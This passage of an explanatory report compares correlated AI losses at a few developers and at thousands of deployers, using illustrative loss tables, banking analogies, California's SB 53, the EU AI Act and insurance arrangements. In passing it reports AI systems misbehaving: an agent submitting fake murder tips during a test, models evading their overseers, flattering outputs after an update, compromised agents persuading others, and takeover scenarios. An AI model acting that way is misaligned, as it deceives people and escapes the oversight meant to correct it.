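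Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because the theorem assumes that the bottom-up figure includes every source of risk. An actual estimate includes only the sources someone thought of. Before June 2026, a list of events and a regression could have agreed closely even if both covered only outages and attacks and left out a forced withdrawal.

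## Are many small deployers riskier than a few large developers?

The estimates so far cover losses at deployers. A few large developers could also do great damage, some of it before a model reaches any customer. Which group is riskier depends on how rare a disaster one considers. The comparison is awkward because one flaw can cause losses in both groups.

### Where the harm starts

A developer can cause harm with a model it has never sold. Thieves can copy the model's weights. The developer's staff can give an unreleased model work, and the model may get around their supervision. A test during training can also affect the outside world. Hindustan Times mentions an AI agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running the agent, which was one of its own models, so no deployer could have prevented the incident.

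Other harms occur only when a deployer puts the model to use. A model that misreads dates does little damage until a repair firm lets it book engineers, and the total damage depends on what thousands of such firms allow it to do.

A single flaw in a model can harm both its developer and its deployers. Suppose training leaves a model prone to writing insecure code. The developer's own systems then have security holes, and so do the products of software firms that use the model. An analyst who treats these as separate events will miss that the losses occur together, and may also count some money twice. If the deployers sue the developer and recover $50 million, that amount should be added to the developer's loss and subtracted from the deployers' loss.

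### Two groups with the same average loss

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $200 million loss. The total loss averages 5 × 0.01 × $200 million = $10 million a year. The 10,000 deployers from the earlier example have the same average. Each year, there is a 0.1% chance of an event that costs every one of them $100,000, and each also has a separate 0.9% chance of losing $100,000.

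| | Five developers | 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | nothing | $9 million |
| Standard deviation | $44 million | $32 million |
| 99% value at risk | $200 million | about $11 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $220 million | about $110 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | about $400 million | about $1 billion |

The developers have no loss in 95.1% of years, one loss in 4.8%, and two or more in about 0.1%. Most of the worst 1% of years therefore have one $200 million loss and a few have two, which gives the average of $220 million. Almost all of the worst 0.1% of years have two losses.

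The standard deviation and both 99% measures are higher for the developers, but the 99.9% expected shortfall is higher for the deployers. The ranking by expected shortfall changes at about the 99.6% level, where the measure is the average loss in the worst one in 240 years. The deployers have a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 billion in losses in a year. The developers would cause that much only if all five failed at once, which has a chance of one in 10 billion. An insurer that plans for the worst year in a century would worry more about the developers, and a government that plans for rarer disasters, more about the deployers.

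All of these figures are invented, and changing one assumption at a time shows how little it takes to alter the ranking.

| Change to the example | Developers, 99% shortfall | Deployers, 99% shortfall | Developers, 99.9% shortfall | Deployers, 99.9% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $220 million | $110 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| The shared event hits only 30% of deployers | $220 million | $41 million | $400 million | $310 million |
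| A tenth of each developer's risk comes from an event that hits all five | $300 million | $110 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Each developer's loss is ten times as large and a tenth as likely | $1 billion | $110 million | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The reach of the shared event matters most for the deployers. If it reaches fewer than about 39% of them, the developers are riskier at the 99.9% level too. The deployers' average loss also falls slightly, to $9.3 million at a reach of 30%. If three developers supply 80% of deployments in equal parts, a fault in one developer's models reaches about 27% of deployers, so the developers would still be riskier at that level. The deployers could be riskier if a jailbreak works on every model, or if all the models get the same case wrong.

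The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful, because an intruder who gets into one company may be able to use the same method on the others. The last row has the largest effect and the least evidence. Nobody knows whether a developer's worst accident would cost $200 million or $20 billion, and with a heavy-tailed loss the developers' shortfall could be almost any size.

To get a total for both groups, an analyst can add their average losses, counting each dollar only once. Adding their expected shortfalls at the 99.9% level gives about $1.4 billion, but that would be correct only if the two groups always had their worst years together. If their losses are independent, the combined shortfall is about $1.02 billion. If the fault that hits all the deployers also causes one developer's $200 million loss, the combined shortfall is about $1.2 billion.

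### A bank and its clones

Bank supervisors have a similar problem with a few giant banks and many small ones. The value at risk of a single bank gives no information about what happens elsewhere when that bank is in trouble. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, therefore propose a conditional measure. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given the condition of one bank. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the difference between two such values:

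ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the bank's loss is at its own VaR) − (system's VaR when the bank's loss is at its median).

If all losses follow bell curves, this equals N⁻¹(q) × σ × ρ, where q is the level of the VaR, σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses, and ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's. With q = 99%, σ = 3% and ρ = 0.5, the system's VaR is about 3.5 percentage points higher when the bank is in distress.

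Liberty Street Economics (2011), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of two institutions with the same VaR, one with a ΔCoVaR of zero and the other with a large ΔCoVaR. A supervisor who looked only at VaR would think them equally risky.

The developers and the deployers differ in much the same way when we compare the rest of the group's losses in years when one member has a loss and years when it doesn't. For the developers, the 99% VaR of the other four is $200 million in both cases. For the deployers, the 99% VaR of the other 9,999 is about $11 million if a particular hair salon has no loss. If the salon does have a loss, there is a 10% chance that the shared event caused it, so the VaR of the others rises to about $1 billion. The salon's own loss is only $100,000 and doesn't cause the others' losses.

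Adrian and Brunnermeier argue that splitting a bank into identical smaller banks should not reduce the total systemic risk recorded by their measure, ΔCoVaR. Suppose a supervisor splits a dangerous bank into ten clones, each with a tenth of every loan. Each clone's losses, as a percentage of its size, have the same correlation with the system as the original bank's, so each clone has the same ΔCoVaR. Multiplied by size to give a dollar figure, each clone's ΔCoVaR is a tenth of the original, and the ten add up to the whole. The total is unchanged because the same borrowers will still default at the same time. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such a group of small banks "systemic as a herd". Ten thousand deployers that use one model in the same way are a herd in this sense, and their shared risk is that of one deployer 10,000 times the size.

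The measure can miss an exposed firm. If the salon had a 20% chance of failing each year for reasons unrelated to the shared event, the event would account for only about 0.5% of its failures. That is too few to change the others' 99% VaR, even though the salon would be as exposed to the event as before. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe a venture-capital firm in this position and suggest reversing the condition to find the firms that a crisis would hurt most.

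ΔCoVaR doesn't identify causes either, because it mixes the harm one bank does to others with the harm all banks suffer from a common source, so Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using it as a regulatory target or as a basis for taxes. A tax on each deployer's ΔCoVaR would charge 10,000 firms for a fault that only the developer can fix.

### Too many to fail

Governments rescue some banks because they are too big to fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, argue that small banks can get the same protection by failing together. Their basic model has two equal banks, two industries and a regulator. Each bank chooses an industry to lend to, and then events unfold as follows:

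1. If one bank fails, the other buys it and goes on managing its loans, so little value is lost.
2. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them. Outside investors would manage the loans badly, and the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue both banks.
3. The banks foresee this. Lending to the same industry makes it more likely that they will fail together and be rescued, so they may choose to do so.

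The regulator would like to promise never to rescue anyone, but the banks wouldn't believe it, because a rescue is still the cheaper choice once both have failed. The regulator could discourage them by taking most of the shares in any bank it rescues. But owners left with a small stake may prefer projects that benefit them personally to ones that make the bank money.

A large bank has reason to differ from a small one, because it can buy the small bank if the small bank fails alone. The small bank can't buy the large one, so it does better by copying it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence from before the debt crisis of 1982–84, when regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries. They accept that banks also herd for other reasons, such as managers' concern for their reputations.

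Reputation seems the more likely motive for deployers. A repair firm has little reason to expect a government rescue, but its customers may be more forgiving of an outage that hit every firm in town. Most deployers probably choose a popular model because it is good and cheap, which leads to the same concentration without any strategy.

The part of the argument about buyers applies better here. When one repair firm's booking system fails, its customers can call a competitor, but when all the firms' systems fail together, the competitors can't help, so each failure does more harm than it would have done alone. The example of the 10,000 deployers puts each loss at $100,000 in both cases, so it probably understates the harm from a shared failure.

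### Where deployers differ from banks

Two deployers of one model differ more than the two halves of a split bank, which own the same loans. The deployers have different instructions, customers and human checks, so a fault may hurt one and not the other.

Banks also harm one another in ways that most deployers do not. A bank in trouble sells assets, which lowers their price and causes losses at other banks that hold them. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider such indirect effects more important than those of direct contracts between banks. A wrong booking at a repair firm doesn't reduce the value of a hair salon's bookings. The difference will shrink if deployers' agents start trading and negotiating with each other.

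A shared AI fault is also easier to fix at its source. No bank could have reversed the fall in American house prices in 2008, but a developer can usually correct its model or restore an older version. The comparison with banks therefore probably exaggerates how long a shared AI fault would last, at least for rented models.

Banks have capital, a reserve of money that can absorb any kind of loss. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an AI agent's safeguards are not interchangeable in this way. For instance, a limit on payments doesn't prevent a leak of medical records. They also argue that irreversible harms have to be prevented, because no reserve can undo them.

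The biggest practical difference is in the available data. Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated their measure from the weekly share prices of 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013. They also built a forward-looking version, because risk tends to build up while markets are calm. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared in the crisis of 2007–09. Quiet periods may be dangerous with AI too, since firms have a reason to drop their checks after a year without faults, but no weekly price would record the change.

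### The gravest harm and the most common

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the risks of very capable models with those of widely used ones. The most capable models might help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, though people disagree about how likely that is. A widely used model can do harm through ordinary use, even if it isn't especially capable. For example, if a model tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, each conversation matters little, but millions of them could shift public opinion.

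Röttger and colleagues judge that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already. Their judgement about catastrophe does not cover models in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where a shared fault would be most likely to kill people or stop essential services.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an economic reason to concentrate on developers' rare disasters. Companies gain business by fixing the frequent small errors that annoy customers, but they gain almost nothing by making a catastrophe less likely, because customers can't see the difference. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The argument seems right about small errors, but it doesn't cleanly separate developers from deployers.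 Customers also can't see the risk of a fault that many deployers share but that occurs only once in a thousand years, so competition wouldn't push companies to fix it either.

Other writers expect the worst outcome to come from many systems together. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which a war, cyberattack or natural disaster pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures make the shock worse, which causes more systems to fail, until people can no longer recover control. His scenario assumes much more than an ordinary bug, because some of the systems have also learned to seek influence for themselves.

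The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust weaken society over years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. A yearly loss curve would not show this, because no single year need look exceptional. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), add that testing each AI agent alone is not enough, because groups of agents can also fail through their interaction.

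None of these arguments about what could happen includes a frequency, so none can be placed on a loss curve. The case for accumulated harm from many deployers has better evidence for its early stages, because shared errors and joint outages have already occurred. The case that a few large developers are riskier rests on the greater possible severity of the harm.

Developers are also easier to oversee because there are few of them. In the example, an inspector who visited five developers and eliminated the shared event would cut the deployers' 99.9% expected shortfall from $1 billion to about $12 million. But their average loss would fall only from $10 million to $9 million a year, because the deployers' own mistakes would remain. An inspector at the developer can't see whether a repair firm checks its bookings. So even someone who mainly fears joint losses at deployers has good reason to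 start with the developers, though most of the ordinary harm would remain.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, notes that the law regulates developers, not the businesses that use AI with customers.

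The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by three conditions:

- The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm must arise from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

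An outage, a forced withdrawal or a month of misread dates meets none of the descriptions in the last condition, whatever it costs. The single-incident condition could exclude other joint losses. Suppose a flaw causes unsupervised agents at 10,000 deployers to take $150,000 each from customers by false pretences, for a total of $1.5 billion. A court might well see one incident if this all happened on one night, but it might see 10,000 incidents, each far below the threshold, if it happened in different places over eighteen months. The law doesn't define "incident", so it's unclear whether the common cause would be enough to make them one.

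An earlier draft of the law covered a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final wording, which appears in a later analysis by the California State Assembly, lowers the threshold and drops "scheme, or course of conduct." That change made the law stricter about one large accident but possibly weaker about many connected small ones.

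SB 53 focuses more on harm from how developers secure and use their own models. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and manage risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. If someone steals a model's weights and even one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it within 15 days. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents. It will also review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, but the law doesn't require this for the definition of catastrophic risk.

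The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, and the harm need not come from a single incident, so accumulated harm fits it more easily than it fits California's. But because the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it is unclear how far an ordinary fault in a widely used model would count.

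The number of users can help bring a model under the stricter rules of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists business users and end users among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. According to Röttger and colleagues, the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

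That is a poor count of deployers, because a software supplier like Podium counts only once. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting API customers can greatly understate reach, and suggest that every large provider of model access report its number of monthly users. That number would still leave out people who don't interact with the model directly, such as someone whose job application it rejects.

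In practice, the rules tend to focus on frontier capabilities. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice for the Act and found that all four risks it singled out came from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The draft mentioned bias and the number of users as secondary considerations. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the Act for making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. That flexibility could let the Commission act on accumulated harm without a new law, but developers can't easily predict when it would.

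### Who could pay for the damage?

Whether victims receive compensation depends on the assets of whoever is liable. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't own enough to pay what a court could order. Trout examined whether the main AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

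A start-up's high valuation is of limited help to people it harms, because most of that value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. The staff can leave for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Trout's figures are from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much larger since. In late 2026, Hindustan Times described the biggest developers as able to cover many liabilities, though a major incident could still overwhelm them.

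Each deployer has less money than a developer, but it needs to cover only its own part of the damage. Suppose each developer can pay up to $150 million, nine in ten deployers can pay up to $100,000, and the rest can pay nothing. When one developer causes a $200 million loss, $50 million goes unpaid. The deployers leave about $900,000 unpaid in an ordinary year and about $100 million in the year of the shared event. Across all years, unpaid damage averages $2.5 million a year for the developers and $1 million for the deployers. The result would change if the shared event also made deployers poorer, since a firm that has lost a week's income is less able to compensate its customers.

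A company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Trout expected this to be the main problem with AI developers but concluded that the race for market share influences their leaders more. Trout therefore argues that requiring OpenAI or xAI to keep $20 billion in cash would probably change those leaders' behaviour very little.

Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have asked the US government to provide a backstop for AI liabilities. A backstop could compensate victims when a bankrupt developer could not, but Trout lists the prospect of public money among the reasons companies take too little care. A backstop would do little for a deployer whose contract caps its claim against the developer at a year of fees, because the developer would not legally owe anything above the cap.

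## Can diversification, repair or insurance shrink the shared loss?

A deployer that can claim back only a year of fees has good reason to avoid the loss. If deployers use different models, a single fault reaches fewer of them. A backup lets one firm keep working through an outage, quick repair shortens a fault, and separating agents stops trouble from spreading between them. Insurance mostly moves the loss to somebody else, though insurers can require precautions.

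### Spreading firms across several models

In the earlier example, 10,000 deployers share one model and face a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that costs each of them $100,000, on top of their separate losses. Suppose they instead divide equally among three models, each with its own 0.1% chance of such an event.

| | Average yearly loss | 99% expected shortfall | 99.9% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
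| One model | $10 million | about $110 million | about $1 billion |
| Three models, independent faults | $10 million | about $110 million | about $340 million |
| Three models, half of the fault risk common to all | $10 million | about $110 million | about $680 million |

The 99% figure hardly changes, because the events are a third as large but three times as likely, and nearly all of them still fall within the worst 1% of years. Spreading deployers across three models helps only with the rarest losses, and a weakness shared by all three, such as a universal jailbreak, can cancel much of that benefit.

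An individual deployer gains nothing from diversification, since its own chance of a loss is still 1%, and it may be worse off if it switches to a less reliable model. Suppose model A fails in 1% of years and model B in 1.2%, independently, and a failure stops every firm that uses the model. Each firm does best with A, but if all 10,000 choose it, there is a 1% chance each year that they all stop together. If half use B instead, the average number of firms stopped each year rises from 100 to 110.

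The split can still be better for the public, because a failure does more harm when competitors have failed too. If total harm grows with the square of the number of failed firms and reaches $1 billion when all of them fail, the split reduces average harm from $10 million to about $5.6 million a year. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of failures, the split raises the average from $10 million to $11 million.

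A regulator has to choose between letting every firm minimise its own risk and making some firms use a slightly worse model for the sake of the rest. Few firms would volunteer, because a firm that chose the worse model would bear all of its own extra risk and get very little of the benefit. Nobody has measured how quickly the harm from a shared AI failure grows with the number of firms, so it isn't clear that a regulator should intervene.

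### Harm from a shared algorithm that works

Variety can improve decisions even when nothing fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms can make worse decisions by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own staff and never breaks down.

In a simplified version of their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter identifies that candidate 60% of the time, independently of the other. An algorithm identifies the candidate 80% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking, so when it misses the candidate, both firms do.

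| Chance that a firm hires the outstanding candidate | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Two independent recruiters both overlook the candidate 16% of the time, so one of the firms makes the hire 84% of the time, a 42% chance for each. With the shared algorithm, one of them makes the hire 80% of the time. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each firm's chance falls from 42% to 40%.

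In this example, the loss arises only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, if one firm uses the algorithm, the other does better with its own recruiter. Above 84%, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the recruiters' at which both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off.

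The loss from sharing a ranking is small in the calculated examples. In one with two firms and three candidates, the average quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. With three firms, the value of each hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears in one standard model of ranking errors. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In other constructed cases, sharing turns a gain into a loss. These results are all theoretical, and an actual loss of this kind would be hard to notice because it involves no malfunction.

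Applicants may see this differently from employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many employers, a fixed number of jobs, and applicants who also have preferences. Employers can only estimate each applicant's true value. They either share one estimate or make independent ones, and they offer jobs to everyone whose estimate exceeds a common threshold.

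When employers estimate an applicant's value independently, the applicant needs only one high enough estimate to be hired. With many employers, an applicant's highest estimate becomes a good guide to their true value, provided very large errors are rare enough. Employers as a group then hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each judges poorly. When employers share one estimate, every employer rejects a strong applicant whose score is unluckily low, and a weaker applicant is hired instead.

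The number of people without a job is the same whether or not firms share an estimate. But under a shared estimate, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at every firm and can take the job they like best. Applicants therefore gain on average, while employers lose. For some strong applicants, a shared estimate raises the chance of getting their first choice but lowers the chance of getting any job.

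A shared estimate also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many employers. If ten employers judge independently and an applicant has a 10% chance with each, the applicant has a 65% chance of at least one offer, compared with 10% if all ten use the same score.

Peng and Garg assume that employers agree on what makes a good applicant, and they don't consider whether a shared algorithm spreads racial or other bias. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that they also leave out the process of matching people to jobs. If every firm pursues the same top candidates first, some may waste weeks on people who take other jobs. Still, Peng and Garg's result is a good reason not to assume that everyone assessed by a shared model would be better off with many models.

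### A backup for one firm

A firm can also use two models itself, which benefits it directly. In the earlier table of four events, a firm that does critical work with a model and can't switch loses, on average,

0.2 × $20,000 + 0.02 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $140,000 = $6,600 a year

from outages and a forced withdrawal. A working backup is worth buying if it costs less than that. If all 3,000 such firms had one, the average total loss would fall from about $24 million to $4.5 million a year. The 99% expected shortfall would fall much less, from about $685 million to $450 million, because the largest event is a month of wrong answers that nobody notices.

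The firm can notice an outage and switch models, but it usually won't notice a wrong answer. To catch wrong answers, it has to give every case to both models and have its staff check the disagreements. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 5%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. Comparing the answers then reduces undetected errors from 10% of cases to 3%, but the firm pays for two models and its staff must check 12% of cases. If the models' errors were independent and each model chose at random among three wrong answers, undetected errors would fall to about 0.3% of cases.

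A second model may share the first one's errors because of its training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer can use one dataset to train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. This is possible if the errors come from random choices made during training, since another run may turn out differently. But if the data contain no examples of some group of people, every model trained on them may fail that group. For a group that makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody. The developer would need about 4,600 records to get that chance below 1%, however many models it trains.

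Backups for outages are also limited by capacity, because many firms may need them at the same time. Suppose three developers each handle a third of all requests and could each handle 20% more. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other two can serve only 80 of every 100 requests. Unless they prioritize their existing customers, a fifth of all requests fail, including some from firms that never used the failed model. If they do, only 40% of the displaced requests get through.

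Leung and colleagues therefore want second-source capacity to be "real rather than nominal", and one check they list is a failover test, in which the firm cuts off its main model and sees whether its work continues. The test would show whether the firm's instructions work on the second model and whether both models depend on the same cloud company, but not what happens when thousands of other firms switch in the same hour. To secure capacity in that situation, the firm needs a contract that reserves it, which it has to pay for even in years without an outage.

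### One repair for everyone

One correction to a shared model can reach every user. Suppose a fault costs each of 10,000 deployers $100 a day. If the developer corrects it centrally after five days, the total loss is $5 million. If each deployer runs its own copy and they take an average of 30 days to install the correction, the loss is $30 million.

A large developer can also spread the cost of prevention. A $50 million testing programme costs $5,000 for each of 10,000 deployers, none of which could pay for it alone. If the programme halved the yearly chance of the shared event in the earlier example, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the 99% expected shortfall would fall from about $110 million to about $60 million. Dividing the deployers among three models could not achieve that reduction. The 99.9% expected shortfall would fall to about $510 million, compared with about $340 million for three models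 with independent faults. To match that lower figure, the single developer would have to cut the chance of the event to about a third of its original level.

Some of a large developer's extra spending may only offset the extra danger its model attracts. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a widely shared model is an appealing target because an attacker can develop one exploit and use it against every deployer.

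Repair also does little for irreversible harm, such as a leak of medical records. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting such an event afterwards does not change the expected shortfall. Only preventing the harm or exposing fewer agents to it helps. The two are interchangeable in their formula, so halving the share of exposed agents reduces the shared part of the risk as much as preventing half of the harm.

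The channel that delivers a repair to everyone can deliver a fault just as quickly. Faulty updates caused the CrowdStrike failure and made GPT-4o flatter users. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock like any other.

A staged release limits the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few deployers first. Suppose the fault costs each deployer $1,000 a day and the developer needs two days to notice it. If the developer releases the update to all 10,000 deployers at once, they lose $20 million in total. If it starts with 1% of them and waits three days before releasing the update to the rest, the loss is $200,000.

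Releasing an update in stages limits the shared loss only if the first group encounters the fault. If each deployer sends 1,000 requests a day, the first 100 deployers send 300,000 in three days. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about 30 times. One that occurs once in 10 million would have only a 3% chance of appearing, but it would occur about once a day after release to all 10,000 deployers. A fault that depends on a date or a new tax form may not appear until every deployer has the update.

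A fault may appear during a staged release and still go unrecognised. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 began at about the scale of a first release stage, and the company took weeks to recognise it. A staged release therefore needs both a waiting period and a comparison between users of the old and new versions.

Caution also does harm when the update is a correction. Holding back a security fix for three days leaves 99% of deployers exposed, while attackers may learn from the update what to look for. A developer could reasonably release urgent fixes faster than new behaviour, as long as it can restore the previous version quickly. Deployers face the same choice when they decide whether to stay on a fixed model version, which protects them from bad updates but delays good ones.

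### Keeping trouble from spreading between agents

When agents exchange messages or call one another as tools, a compromise can pass from one to the next. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a branching ratio,

β = c × q,

where c is the average number of links each agent has and q is the chance that a compromise passes along any one link. Roughly, β is the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. In their model the links are random and the trouble starts at one randomly chosen agent. The table applies it to 10,000 agents with ten links each.

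| Chance of transmission per link | Branching ratio | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 on average |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 on average |
| 11% | 1.1 | about 1,800, with a probability of 18%; otherwise few |
| 15% | 1.5 | about 5,800, with a probability of 58%; otherwise few |

Each chain of infections dies out if the ratio β is below 1. Above that threshold, an outbreak can grow until it runs short of new agents to infect. The share S of the population it reaches is then given by S = 1 − e^(−βS). Raising transmission from 9% to 11% is enough to turn a small local outbreak into one that affects nearly a fifth of all agents.

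Separation therefore helps little when the ratio is 0.5 but a great deal when it is close to 1 or above. At a ratio of 1.5, dividing the agents into ten isolated groups reduces the largest outbreak from about 5,800 agents to about 580, even if each agent still has ten links within its group. Using different models can also reduce the ratio. If half of an agent's links go to agents on another model, and an exploit crosses those links only 3% of the time instead of 15%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.9.

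The limit of 580 holds only for trouble that starts in one place. An attacker who gets into all ten groups can cause as much damage as before. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that a compromised agent can persuade other agents through ordinary messages, so blocking its technical access isn't enough if it can still write to them.

Agents can also create a joint loss without sharing a model, if they defer to one another more under stress. Suppose agents ignore each other's losses in calm years, but in a stressful year every dollar of average loss elsewhere adds 50 cents to each agent's own loss. Every agent's average loss then doubles in the stressful year. Nagaraj and Lee show that separating agents into groups reduces this risk if the groups' stressful periods come at different times. Separation would not help in a panic across the whole market or after a faulty update to a model that all the groups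 use.

### Why the shared part is hard to insure

Leung and colleagues test eight representative AI risks against six conditions for insurability. An invented answer from a chatbot meets all of them, but the failure of a widely used foundation model does not:

- *Randomness* holds, because customers don't choose when a model fails.
- *Assessable odds and severity* hold only in part. Developers publish accounts of past failures, but there are few to learn from.
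- *Independence of losses* fails, since one fault affects every customer of the model.
- *A limited maximum loss* fails, because the number of customers is large and growing.
- *An affordable premium* fails, because a price that covered the largest joint loss would be more than customers would pay.
- *Absence of deliberate or careless loss* largely holds, because customers don't control the developer.

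Insurance is hard to afford mainly because of the money an insurer has to keep ready. Claims from the 10,000 deployers would average $10 million a year, or $1,000 each, but the insurer needs about $1 billion to survive the shared event. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $80 million a year, or $8,000 per deployer. Each deployer would then pay $9,000 a year to insure against an average annual loss of $1,000.

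The premium could be lower. If the same $1 billion also backed nine unrelated risks of similar size, such as earthquakes in different regions, each deployer's share of the capital cost would be about $800, though there would be a small chance of two disasters in one year. The affordability condition therefore looks easier to meet than Leung and colleagues suggest, provided someone can pool the unrelated risks.

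*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. The assessment found that generative AI failed three of nine conditions for insurability outright and had trouble with five more. CSIS considers the most basic failure to be that insurers can't see which models their customers use, for what, or with what safeguards. Better information would help an insurer price one firm's mistakes and limit its exposure to the shared loss. An insurer that knows 3,000 of its customers depend on one model could still face 3,000 claims at once if that model fails, but it can stop taking on more customers who depend on it.

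### Six ways to share the loss

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements by the condition each one relaxes. The table lists the six in the order they expect them to develop.

| Arrangement | What it eases | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims | Uncertain legal costs for some claims, such as copyright | Doesn't reduce joint losses |
| Customers using several models, with contractual assurances | Dependence on one developer | The backup has to work |
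| Insurer or pool owned by its members | Affordability, since members bear routine losses and buy cover for large ones | Needs members with similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool, in which insurers share large losses | Dependence and affordability across many insurers | Hard to define who belongs and to keep bad risks out |
| Catastrophe bond | The largest losses, which investors take on | No accepted trigger for payment |
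| Government backstop | Losses too large for private capital | Weakens the incentive to take care; political cost |

The first two arrangements already exist because they require only contracts and purchasing decisions. A member-owned pool seems less suitable for shared faults than for routine ones. It works best when members are alike, but similar firms are also likely to buy the same software and so have losses at the same time.

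A catastrophe bond pays investors interest and uses their money to cover losses if a stated event occurs. For AI, an insurer would need a trigger that anyone can verify, such as an outage of more than 24 hours. A bond with that trigger wouldn't cover a month of wrong answers, and it might pay out even if most firms had switched to backups during the outage. Leung and colleagues think this mismatch between trigger and loss is why no such bond exists for AI.

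Governments have backed risks of this kind before. CSIS's examples are the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents, Britain's 1993 terrorism pool and the 2002 US terrorism insurance law. CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear law is a poor model for AI because it covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator. An AI fault could cause losses at tens of thousands of firms, and officials would have to decide which losses counted as part of the event. CSIS still wants Congress to prepare a backstop for very large joint losses. Trout and colleagues also propose backstops, along with catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

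These arrangements mostly divide the loss differently. To reduce it, insurers would have to demand precautions, such as a tested backup, and verify them. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS concludes that AI insurers need outside inspectors and shared incident data from the start.

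### What insurers cover now

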